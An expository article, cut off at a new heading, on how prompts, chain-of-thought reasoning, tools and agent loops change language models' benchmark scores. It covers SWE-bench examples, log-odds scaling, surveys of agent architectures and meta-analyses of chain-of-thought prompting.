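# Chain-of-thought prompting, tools and agent scaffolds as sources of capability gains in language models

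## What a scaffold is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. People almost always use one through other software, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, which decides what text the model sees, runs the searches and programs the model calls for, and determines when the work ends. This software and the prompts it sends are called the scaffold. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Changing the scaffold can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same.

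Training a new frontier model takes months and an enormous amount of computing, whereas rewriting a scaffold is ordinary software work. Anyone who wants to judge how capable AI systems are, or how fast they are improving, therefore has to ask whether a gain came from the model or the scaffold.

### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software running the model picks one (the most probable, or one drawn at random according to the probabilities), adds it to the text, and has the model calculate again. This repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the software cuts it off. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested an early coding model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their software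 stopped the model as soon as it began a second function, because it would otherwise have kept writing more functions.

Text produced this way only grows. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, pointed out that such a model has no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so a solution that goes wrong early tends to stay wrong. (A model can write "that was a mistake" further on, and newer models often do, but the mistake remains in the text that it is continuing.)

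The prompt is the text a model starts from. It may contain a question, instructions, worked examples or whole documents. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can read at one time, and it has to fit both the prompt and whatever the model has written since. The model has no other memory of what has happened during a task, so it can use something that has dropped out of the window only if the scaffold puts it back.

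Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts huge collections of text well. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material or with rewards for good outputs, changes the parameters again. Running the finished model is called inference, and it does not change the parameters. A scaffold acts only at inference. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the term "inference-time enhancements" for techniques that improve a system's performance after its initial training without changing the underlying model.

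### The scaffold and the score

The scaffold is everything around a fixed model that shapes how it works on a task: prompts, tools, control loop, memory and selection of answers. Many sources from 2026 call it the "harness". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Some writers use "scaffolding" only for software that lets a model plan and act, but it is hard to define a scaffold in a way that excludes the prompt. The research group Epoch AI compared how four evaluation libraries put the same multiple-choice science questions to a model. Only some of the templates tell the model to think step by step, and the default randomness in picking tokens ranges from none to a good deal. Across different prompts and randomness settings, one recent model averaged between 74% and 80%, a difference that could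 be due to chance on a set of 198 questions. The choice of scaffold matters much more on tasks that take many actions.

A benchmark score thus describes a model and its scaffold together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write it as B(M, H), the score of model M under harness, or scaffold, H. A leaderboard that lists only one number beside a model's name omits the scaffold. In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of a set of programming tasks under one scaffold and 55.4% under another, and there is no more reason to call one figure "the model's score" than the other.

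The boundary between model and scaffold also moves. Written reasoning began as a scaffold technique, because users had to prompt a model for it, but developers now train reasoning models to produce it at length without being asked.

### One bug in four set-ups

Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python, uses a pattern to check that a new username contains only permitted characters. The pattern used to end in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either at the end of the text or just before a final line break, so "alice" followed by a line break passed the check. The fix is to replace the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end. Two classes in the same file had the faulty pattern, so both need the fix.

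This bug is a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. A system receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must return a patch, which is text that specifies which lines to change. Hidden tests then run on the patched code. Some of these tests failed on the original code and must now pass, and the rest check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

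Direct answering means having the model give its answer at once, with no written reasoning. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used the purest form of this method. It ended each prompt with "Answer:" and counted whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the reply. To fix a bug, the model also has to see the code. The codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, too many for the context windows of the time, so Jimenez and colleagues used a simple search program to choose files that shared words with the bug report. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. The best model they tested in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the issues. On the username bug, a model that receives the right file may write the right patch, or it may correct one class and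 overlook the other. If it receives the wrong files, it has to guess what the faulty lines look like.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. One extra sentence in the prompt may be enough to produce it. The model might now write down what a dollar sign matches, conclude that a trailing line break gets through, and note that the fault could occur in other patterns too. These sentences become part of the text the model is continuing, so the patch can build on conclusions that the model would have no room to write down if it answered directly. On arithmetic word problems, for example, a small model that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned to write full solutions solved 20.6%, compared with 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to give only the final answer. But a chain of thought adds no new facts about the repository, such as the contents of a file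 the model has not seen.

Tools fill that gap by giving the model information that was not in the prompt. A tool call is structured text in a model's output that makes the scaffold run something, such as a search or a program, and return the result. The model could search the whole repository for the faulty pattern, find both classes and open the file. It could also run a line of Python to check whether "alice" plus a line break matches. But if the set-up allows some lookups and then a single final patch, an error in the patch goes unnoticed.

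In an agent loop, the model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example. At each turn the model writes a short thought and one command. A file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, and an edit command replaces a chosen range of lines. If an edit breaks the code's syntax, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error. To save space in the context window, the scaffold shortens all but the last five results to one line each, and it ends any run that has cost four dollars. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden, but the loop lets the model get feedback on its work by writing and running its own tests. A model working on the username bug, for example, can test the bad username on both classes, see that one still accepts it, and go back to fix the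 second pattern.

A model may have seen the solution to a public bug during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced this repair from the task's identification number alone, evidently from memory. A model that remembers the answer may succeed in all four set-ups, and the scaffold will then appear to add nothing.

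### Six benchmarks

Most of the measurements of scaffolds come from a small number of benchmarks, and these six recur:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic.
- MMLU, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing scores 25%.
- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, and a solution counts if it passes a set of tests.
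- SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.
- GAIA, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, introduced, has 466 questions that call for web browsing, reading files or using other tools, each with one short answer. In 2023 people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins 15%.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks such as compiling code or configuring a system. As *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it, each comes with an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, tests and a reference solution.

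Guo and colleagues regard MMLU and HumanEval as increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmarks to distinguish between them.

### Gains from the scaffold, gains from the model

Suppose that two models attempt the same tasks, each under two scaffolds. The scores in this table are invented.

| Invented scores | Direct answering | Agent loop | Gain from the scaffold |
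|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (older) | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Model B (newer) | 75% | 92% | +17 points |
| Gain from the model | +25 points | +12 points | |

Gains are given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Each row shows the gain from changing the scaffold while the model stays the same, and each column shows the gain from changing the model while the scaffold stays the same.

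The agent loop adds 30 points to Model A's score but only 17 to Model B's. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Its size here is 17 − 30 = −13 points. (The columns give the same number, 12 − 25.) An interaction makes it unclear how much of a combined gain is due to the scaffold. Suppose a company replaces Model A under direct answering with Model B in an agent loop, and its score rises from 50% to 92%. The scaffold accounts for 17 of the 42 points if the company upgrades the model first, but 30 if it upgrades the scaffold first. Readers need the other two cells of the table to see this ambiguity.

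Changing the scaffold can also change which model scores higher. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo on the full SWE-bench. When a search program chose the files and the model wrote a patch in one go, Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%. In their agent loop, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47% and Claude 3 Opus 10.46%. They had developed the loop's commands around GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain part of the reversal. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that different scaffolds rank the same models similarly on some benchmarks but show little agreement on others. *SciWorkBench* (2026) finds that neither of two leading coding scaffolds is consistently better across four models.

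Evaluators can give every model the same scaffold, as SWE-bench does in a ranking where each model gets only a command line and a minimal agent loop. Zhang and colleagues stress that the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold. Evaluators can instead test every model with every scaffold, which shows how models and scaffolds interact but multiplies the number of runs.

### Why a point at 94% is not a point at 50%

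A gain of one percentage point removes one failure in fifty when the success rate rises from 50% to 51%, and one in six when it rises from 94% to 95%. Percentage points are the right measure for someone who only wants to know how many more tasks get done, but they are a poor guide to how much the system has improved.

The usual remedy is to measure gains in log-odds. If p is the share of tasks solved, the odds are p / (1 − p), the number of successes per failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, ln(p / (1 − p)). A share of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 94% gives odds of about 15.7 and log-odds of 2.75. Rising from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, and rising from 94% to 95% adds 0.19, nearly five times as much. The second gain is equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 55%.

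The choice of scale can make an interaction appear or disappear. In the invented table, the agent loop multiplies Model A's odds by 4 (from 1 to 4) and Model B's by 3.8 (from 3 to 11.5). The scaffold therefore helps the two almost equally in log-odds, although it helps Model A, the older model, far more in percentage points. So a finding that scaffolds matter less for better models may only reflect that their scores have less room to rise. The SWE-agent result holds on any scale because the loop reversed the order of the two models. It added 2.4 to GPT-4 Turbo's log-odds and 1.1 to Claude 3 Opus's.

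Log-odds can also mislead near 100%, where solving a few more tasks changes them a lot. On a 500-task benchmark, going from 94% to 95% takes only five more solved tasks, which could easily be luck. On Terminal-Bench, a single task changes the score by more than a percentage point.

Calculating log-odds against 100% also assumes that a perfect score is attainable. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). Some tests, for example, require a function name that the description never mentions. If no system could pass any of the faulty tasks legitimately, the real ceiling would be near 84%, and log-odds calculated against 100% would understate legitimate gains just below that ceiling. Gains above it might not be legitimate. GPT-5.2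 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on at least one of them its chain of thought used release notes recalled from its training data.

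## How surveys of language-model agents classify scaffolds

Guo and colleagues list 13 earlier surveys of language-model agents, which appeared between August 2023 and May 2026. These surveys cover in detail what scaffolds consist of, but give little information about how much each part adds. Their lists of parts also differ, largely because they place the boundary between model and scaffold differently, and some do not define one at all.

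### The parts of an agent in 2023

*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) surveys two ways of improving the context that a model works from: reasoning and tools. It defines reasoning as breaking a task into simpler subtasks. It adds a more pragmatic definition, giving the model more computation steps before it answers, because nobody fully understood whether models really reason or just write text that makes the right answer likelier. Tools are external modules whose output goes into the context. A model "acts" when it calls a tool that changes something in the virtual or physical world and then reads the result. The survey covers tools and actions together because the model calls both in the same way. For example, Python code that does a sum looks much like Python code that moves a robotic arm. Finally, the survey separates behaviour that developers specify by hand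 from behaviour that the model learns in training.

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing an agent into four modules. The profile module describes the agent's role, usually in the prompt. Memory is either short-term, inside the context window, or long-term, in an outside store that the agent can search. Planning happens with or without feedback from the environment, people or other models. The action module turns decisions into outcomes, with or without external tools. *From Language to Action* (2025) still describes this four-part architecture as widely adopted.

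Wang and colleagues code 31 systems by module, but the scheme fits them loosely. Only six have an entry under profile, and most of those either simulate a community of people or assign job titles to agents that write software together. By contrast, 22 have an entry under planning, and 17 of these plan with feedback. The profile module reflects an interest in simulating people that was strong in 2023, and it matters much less for a scaffold that fixes bugs.

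*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent into brain, perception and action. Perception covers text, images, sound and other input, while action covers written output, tool use and physical movement. The brain is mainly the language model, but it also includes memory, knowledge, reasoning and planning. The analogy is natural but awkward for measurement, because the brain combines what the model gained in training with what software supplies while it runs. Xi and colleagues were more interested in the model. They thought earlier agent research had neglected general abilities, and they called improving the model's inherent capabilities the pivotal factor in further progress.

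*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) offers a conceptual framework drawn from cognitive science and older symbolic AI. It treats a language model as a probabilistic version of a production system, a program that repeatedly finds a rule matching the current situation and applies it. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarizes the framework, an agent has working, long-term and procedural memory, internal actions such as reasoning or updating its memory, and external actions such as calling a tool. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. On the username bug, for example, an agent might propose patching one class or searching for the pattern elsewhere, judge the search more useful, and run it. This framework comes closer than the others from 2023 to specifying a control loop, but *Towards Open Complex Human-AI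 Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) points out that it leaves human oversight and collaboration between agents open.

Some later surveys organised the field by criteria other than the parts of an agent. According to Guo and colleagues, the 2025 survey by Luo and colleagues organises it by three stages: how developers build agents, how agents collaborate and how they evolve.

### Surveys of the scaffold itself

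Several surveys in 2026 focused on the scaffold. Guo and colleagues describe two from April. Meng and colleagues define the scaffold as a tuple (an ordered list) of six components and trace its history. Li and colleagues divide it into seven layers and sort a large collection of open-source projects by layer, which shows where developers have focused their work and which design principles deployed systems follow. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which Aske Plaat co-wrote, summarizes the idea as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". It groups what agents do into reasoning, acting and interacting, and assigns the scaffold tasks such as building prompts, processing answers, calling tools and tracking state.

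Guo and colleagues' own definition is more detailed. They write an agent as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the scaffold, and then expand H into six runtime components, ⟨I_obs, C, L, I_act, S, V⟩. SWE-agent, the coding scaffold from the previous section, has something for each:

- The observation interface (I_obs) turns the state of the outside world into something the model can read, as the file viewer does.
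- The context manager (C) decides what enters the context window, when and in what form. The shortening of older results belongs here.
- The control loop (L) orders the steps and decides when to retry, delegate or stop.
- The action interface (I_act) turns the model's output into operations, such as edits.
- The state and artifact store (S) keeps whatever must outlast a single call to the model, including logs, plans and edited files.
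- The verification and governance layer (V) checks and restricts the run. SWE-agent's syntax check and spending limit are examples.

M can also be a set of models, in which case the control loop must choose which one acts at each step. The definition separates model from scaffold in a way that suits experiments, because an experimenter can hold M fixed while changing any of the six components.

This scheme does not map neatly onto the older ones. For instance, memory as Wang and colleagues define it includes both saved material and the rules for retrieving it, so it falls under both S and C. The table below is therefore only approximate. It also includes two more surveys. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the efficiency of memory, tool use and planning. *Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) derives five subsystems from systems theory.

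| Survey | What the model sees and remembers | How it decides | How it acts | How the system checks results | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mialon and colleagues, 2023 | Retrieval tools | Reasoning | Tools and actions | – | Hand-written or learned |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Memory | Planning | Action | Feedback, within planning | Profile |
| Xi and colleagues, 2023 | Perception; memory, within the brain | Brain | Action | – | – |
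| Sumers and colleagues, 2023 | Memory | Decision cycle | External actions | Evaluation, within the decision cycle | Internal actions |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Memory | Planning | Tool use | – | – |
| Dao and colleagues, 2026 | Perception and grounding | Reasoning and world model | Action execution | Learning and adaptation | Communication between agents |
| van Duijn and colleagues, 2026 | Prompt construction and state management | Reasoning | Acting | Self-reflection, within reasoning | Interacting |
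| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Observation interface, context manager, state store | Control loop, with the model | Action interface | Verification and governance | – |

The middle columns hardly change over three years, but the outer ones change more. Guo and colleagues split memory into three engineering problems and drop the profile. Checking, which in 2023 was at most a step inside planning, becomes a separate component. This fits the move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, where an uncaught error can spoil every later step.

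### From prompt engineering to agent-native training

Guo and colleagues also present this as a history of four phases, each addressing a problem that the previous one could not solve.

The first is prompt engineering, in which developers work on the wording of a single request. This includes worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts. Better wording cannot supply facts the model lacks.

The second phase, workflows and context engineering, deals with missing information. The context C, previously just the prompt, becomes C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where the pieces cᵢ include instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and memories, and A is the function that assembles them. Developers now work on the functions that retrieve, select and compress the pieces. Guo and colleagues call this approach feedforward. It improves the input to each step. Like the username-bug set-up that had tools but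 no loop, however, it has no built-in way to detect that a step went wrong.

In the third phase, which they call harness engineering, developers design the whole runtime, including sandboxes, saved checkpoints, tests and error recovery. Later in this phase, scaffolds begin to divide work among several models, and researchers start to search for better scaffolds automatically instead of writing them by hand.

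In the fourth phase, agent-native training and co-evolution, developers train models in interactive environments to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. Both the model and the scaffold may then change in response to records of past runs. The model learns to do some of what the scaffold used to do, but the scaffold still provides access to the environment, persistent state and safety controls. Mialon and colleagues' question of whether developers specify a behaviour by hand or train it into the model has therefore become a question about the boundary between the scaffold and the model.

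*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account but divides it differently. It distinguishes two eras of the model (chatbots, then models that reason at length) and two eras of the software around it (agents that call tools, then persistent workspaces with files, permissions and reusable procedures). It treats long chains of thought as part of the model, whereas Guo and colleagues begin with chain-of-thought prompting as a way of using a model. Both are reasonable, since the technique began as a way of using models and later became part of the models themselves.

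Guo and colleagues present their phases as a way of looking at the field, not as strict periods, and all four kinds of work continue today. They also make the stronger claim that the main bottleneck moved from prompts to context to execution. That is plausible, but a history of what engineers worked on cannot establish it. A direct test would vary the prompt, context and control loop on the same tasks, using models from several years.

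### What the surveys reveal about the size of gains

The agent surveys are mostly narrative reviews, which sort systems into classes, describe them and sometimes repeat the scores that the original papers reported. A meta-analysis would instead convert the results of many experiments to a common scale and pool them into one estimate. Guo and colleagues credit only six of the 13 earlier surveys with explicit coverage of benchmarks and evaluation. They seem harsh in leaving out Wang and colleagues, whose survey has a whole section on evaluation, though that section classifies ways of testing agents and does not estimate what each module adds.

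Mialon and colleagues include a table of 12 GSM8K scores taken from four papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raises OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 15.6% to 46.9%, its code-davinci-002 from 19.7% to 63.1%, and Google's PaLM from 17% to 54%. Adding a calculator gives no further gain for text-davinci-002, 2.3 points for code-davinci-002 and 4 points for PaLM. Each comparison uses the same model throughout, so it is fair to conclude that written reasoning mattered far more than the calculator for these models on these problems.

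Other rows are harder to use. The top score, 72%, belongs to PAL, a method in which the model writes its steps as a program, but the table does not list the model used in that row, so a reader cannot tell how much of PAL's lead comes from the method. Adding a verifier to a fine-tuned GPT-3 raises its score from 34% to 55%. But the verifier chooses among several candidate answers, which the system must first generate, and the table does not show how much computation this takes.

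Other surveys judge scaffolds without giving numbers. Wang and colleagues call planning with feedback "considerably more powerful" than planning without it, but their table of 31 systems contains no scores. Dao and colleagues use their 12 design patterns to identify problems in ReAct, an early agent loop, and recommend improvements. Their case study is qualitative, so it gives reasons to expect a gain but no estimate of its size.

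A survey that repeats published gains also repeats any bias in the original papers, and citing more papers of the same kind does not correct for it. Researchers who propose a technique usually choose the model, benchmark and baseline used to test it, and a technique that fails is less likely to be written up.

How a gain is measured also affects how large it looks. Guo and colleagues argue that bigger models bring diminishing returns, citing Meta's Llama 3.1. Training the 405-billion-parameter version took 30.84 million GPU hours, against 7 million for the 70-billion-parameter version, and raised the GSM8K score by only 1.7 points. They do not give the smaller model's score. If it was 95%, for example, the larger model removed about a third of the remaining failures, a bigger improvement than 1.7 points suggests.

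Cost is the biggest gap in these classifications. Yang and colleagues set out the right comparisons, which are performance at a fixed budget or cost at equal performance. They count the costs of tools, memory and retries as well as the cost of generating text. They also note that an agent's output at one step becomes input that adds to the cost of the next. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time. Ten steps then require reading 55,000 tokens, and 20 steps require 210,000. (Yang and colleagues call an agent's growth in resource use exponential, but in this example it is quadratic.) A scaffold that wins by taking twice as many steps may therefore cost almost four times as much to run. Yet their overview table of memory methods has columns for category, mechanism and code, but none for savings.

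Guo and colleagues also had incomplete data. They compare scores for the same model under different scaffolds, but make no claims about which scaffold is cheaper because only 15.2% of the trial records in the public Terminal-Bench logs include a cost in dollars. They propose that future evaluations maximise the value of completed work within limits on cost, delay and risk. This is a sensible target, but nobody can calculate it from current leaderboards.

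Even reliable estimates of each component's contribution might not sum to the gain from the whole scaffold. Guo and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues, in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), found the contributions of scaffold modules to be additive in controlled tests. But Guo and colleagues argue that the six components are tightly coupled. For instance, compressing the context saves money but can remove evidence that a later check needs. Additivity in one scaffold therefore does little to justify summing gains from different papers. Readers can use the surveys as a checklist of what to hold constant in an experiment, and as evidence that one change can move a particular model's score by tens of points. For an average gain, or a gain at equal cost, better sources are Sprague and colleagues' meta-analysis of chain-of-thought prompting, experiments that control the budget, and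 Davidson and colleagues' review, which converts gains into extra training compute.

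## Chain-of-thought prompting and the tasks on which it helps

Chain-of-thought prompting is about the smallest change a developer can make to a scaffold. It changes only the prompt and adds no tools or loop. Its effect is unusually easy to measure, because anyone can run the same model on the same questions with and without it. In these comparisons, it produces large gains on mathematics and other problems that involve manipulating symbols, and small gains or none on most other tasks.

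### A prompt with solved examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the few-shot form of the method. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of solved examples followed by a new question, and the model picks up the pattern. Normally each example consists of a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues put a written solution between the two. This is their opening illustration, slightly reworded:

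> Q: Roger has 5 tennis balls. He buys 2 cans, with 3 balls in each. How many does he have now? A: Roger started with 5 balls. The 2 cans hold 6 more. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. Q: A cafeteria had 23 apples. It used 20 for lunch and then bought 6. How many apples does it have? A:

The model continues the text after the last "A:". Because the example solution includes intermediate steps, the model writes out steps too. It writes that 23 − 20 leaves 3 apples, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer is 9. If the tennis-ball solution is just "The answer is 11", the model copies that pattern and answers 27.

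Wei and colleagues wrote the eight examples in the actual prompts by hand and used them unchanged on four of their five sets of mathematical word problems. Their GSM8K results closely match the gains quoted earlier from Mialon and colleagues' table. With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest version of PaLM scored 56.9%, slightly ahead of the fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier (55%). The gain depended heavily on how many steps a problem needed. PaLM scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without chain-of-thought prompting, but on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, the technique raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

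It also depended on the size of the model:

| PaLM on GSM8K | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 | +1.39 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 | +1.80 |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, so they often did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters, though their 62-billion-parameter model gained 20 points here. Measured in log-odds, most of the change occurs between the two smaller models.

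This threshold applied only to the models of 2022. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested newer models and found that chain-of-thought prompting raised the GSM8K score of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 18.5% to 85.4%. Some of that gain may reflect GSM8K problems in its training data, but a model of that size could now clearly use written steps. By then, developers had begun to train models on step-by-step solutions.

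The wording of the examples mattered on some tasks. Wei and colleagues had three people independently write the solutions used in the examples. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, Google's LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's solutions and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% when the examples had no reasoning. When the researchers tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

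### "Let's think step by step"

Writing solved examples for every task takes effort. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single sentence could replace them. Its method, called zero-shot because it works without examples, prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "A: Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The scaffold then adds that reasoning to the first prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes the sentence.

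Their main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which they tested on 12 datasets. With the trigger phrase, the model scored 78.7% on MultiArith, up from 17.7% without it, and its GSM8K score rose by about 30 points to 40.7%. Eight worked solutions raised the scores further, to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, but eight examples without reasoning reached only 33.8% and 15.6%, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning rather than the examples. Poorly matched examples can even be worse than none. When the researchers used worked solutions from a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge as examples for MultiArith, the model scored 27.0%, far below its score with the trigger phrase alone.

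They also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Phrase before the model's reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (no phrase) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

Phrases that encouraged reasoning helped, while misleading or irrelevant ones did not. Scores still varied by as much as 33 points among the encouraging phrases. Models seem to have become less sensitive to the wording since then. Sprague and colleagues tried four common reasoning prompts with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets and found little difference between them on average.

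Some of the gains that Kojima and colleagues report come from the answer format rather than from reasoning. On the coin task, direct answering scored 12.8%, although guessing between yes and no should get about half right. When they changed the phrase that asks for the final answer to a plain "The answer is", direct answering rose to 53.8%, and the gain from reasoning fell from 79 points to 34. The effect is more extreme on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. The phrase that triggers reasoning raises accuracy there by 42 points with one answer phrase and lowers it by 2 with the other. The arithmetic results barely change with the answer phrase, so they are much safer evidence that reasoning helps.

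### Which tasks benefit

By 2024 many researchers assumed that written reasoning would help with almost any problem that takes thought. Sprague and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis of published results and new experiments.

The meta-analysis started with 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024. The 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice were searched for comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering on the same model and dataset. It excluded models fine-tuned for chain of thought, methods that use several model calls, and systems with external tools. If a paper tried several prompts of one kind, the meta-analysis used the best-performing one. This left 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

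Chain-of-thought prompting raised average scores by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. Across all other categories, which included commonsense questions, reading comprehension, text classification and translation, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Several of the exceptions turned out to involve symbols. One spatial task with a large gain, for example, amounts to counting steps in each direction. Publication bias is less of a concern than in most reviews because Sprague and colleagues included papers in which the comparison was incidental to the main question. However, the 1,218 comparisons are far from independent, since each paper contributed 11 on average.

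The new experiments ran 14 models on 20 datasets, without solved examples. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average scores by category:

| Category | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
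| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as reading-comprehension questions from a law school admission test. Direct answering scored 58% on these questions, which left plenty of room for a gain, so high scores from direct answering do not explain the pattern. The mathematical average probably understates the effect because it includes GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions on which every model scored between 18% and 28% with either prompt, about what guessing would give.

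Chain-of-thought prompting also produced some gains outside mathematics and logic. Sprague and colleagues ran 182 significance tests in the bottom three categories (13 datasets with 14 models each), using a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests, and 59 showed a significant gain. Of these, 26 came from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Ten models improved significantly on StrategyQA and six on MuSR. MuSR includes murder mysteries in which the culprit is whoever has a motive, the means and an opportunity, a rule close to formal logic. GPT-4o's score on these stories rose from 70.8% to 87.6%.

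To find out why chain of thought raised MMLU scores, the researchers divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. As much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with the sign. On questions without it, direct answering and chain of thought were almost equally accurate. The sign explains the gain better than subject labels do, because even in subjects such as business, many of the questions that benefit involve a calculation. It is still a crude marker, and it can't be used to sort every question in advance because it may appear only in the model's reasoning.

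### Planning, calculating and symbolic solvers

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into a formal system that people already agree on, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Solving one takes two stages. The solver has to translate the words into a formal plan, and then carry the plan out. To see which stage benefits from written reasoning, they compared five set-ups on two sets of arithmetic problems and two of logic problems:

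- The model answers directly.
- The model uses an ordinary chain of thought.
- The model writes a formal plan, then gives the answer at once.
- The model writes the plan, then works through it step by step in text.
- The model writes the plan, and an external program executes it.

For arithmetic, the plan was a short Python program, which the Python interpreter ran. For logic, the plan was a set of formal statements, which an automated theorem prover solved. If the interpreter or prover could not read a plan, the system guessed on multiple-choice questions and scored zero on the rest.

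Having a plan accounted for only a minor part of the gain on many datasets. Models needed to work through the plan in writing to do well, especially on arithmetic. But the external solver beat both kinds of written working in most cases. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly because it lets a model carry out a calculation and keep track of the intermediate results, which it does less reliably than a program. (Why text should help with this at all is the subject of the next section.)

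Results on GSM8K-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, support this explanation. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 95.8% on the original and 60.3% on the hard version. The plan for solving each problem stays much the same when the numbers grow, so most of the drop presumably comes from arithmetic errors.

A solver cannot handle a question such as where to look for a toy car, because there is no agreed way to formalize it, and chain-of-thought prompting did not help much on such questions either. In 2024, the method gave its largest gains on problems for which a better tool already existed. This counts more against relying on chain of thought alone than against using it at all, because a model still has to select the calculation, and many real tasks mix calculation with judgement.

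### When reasoning lowers the score

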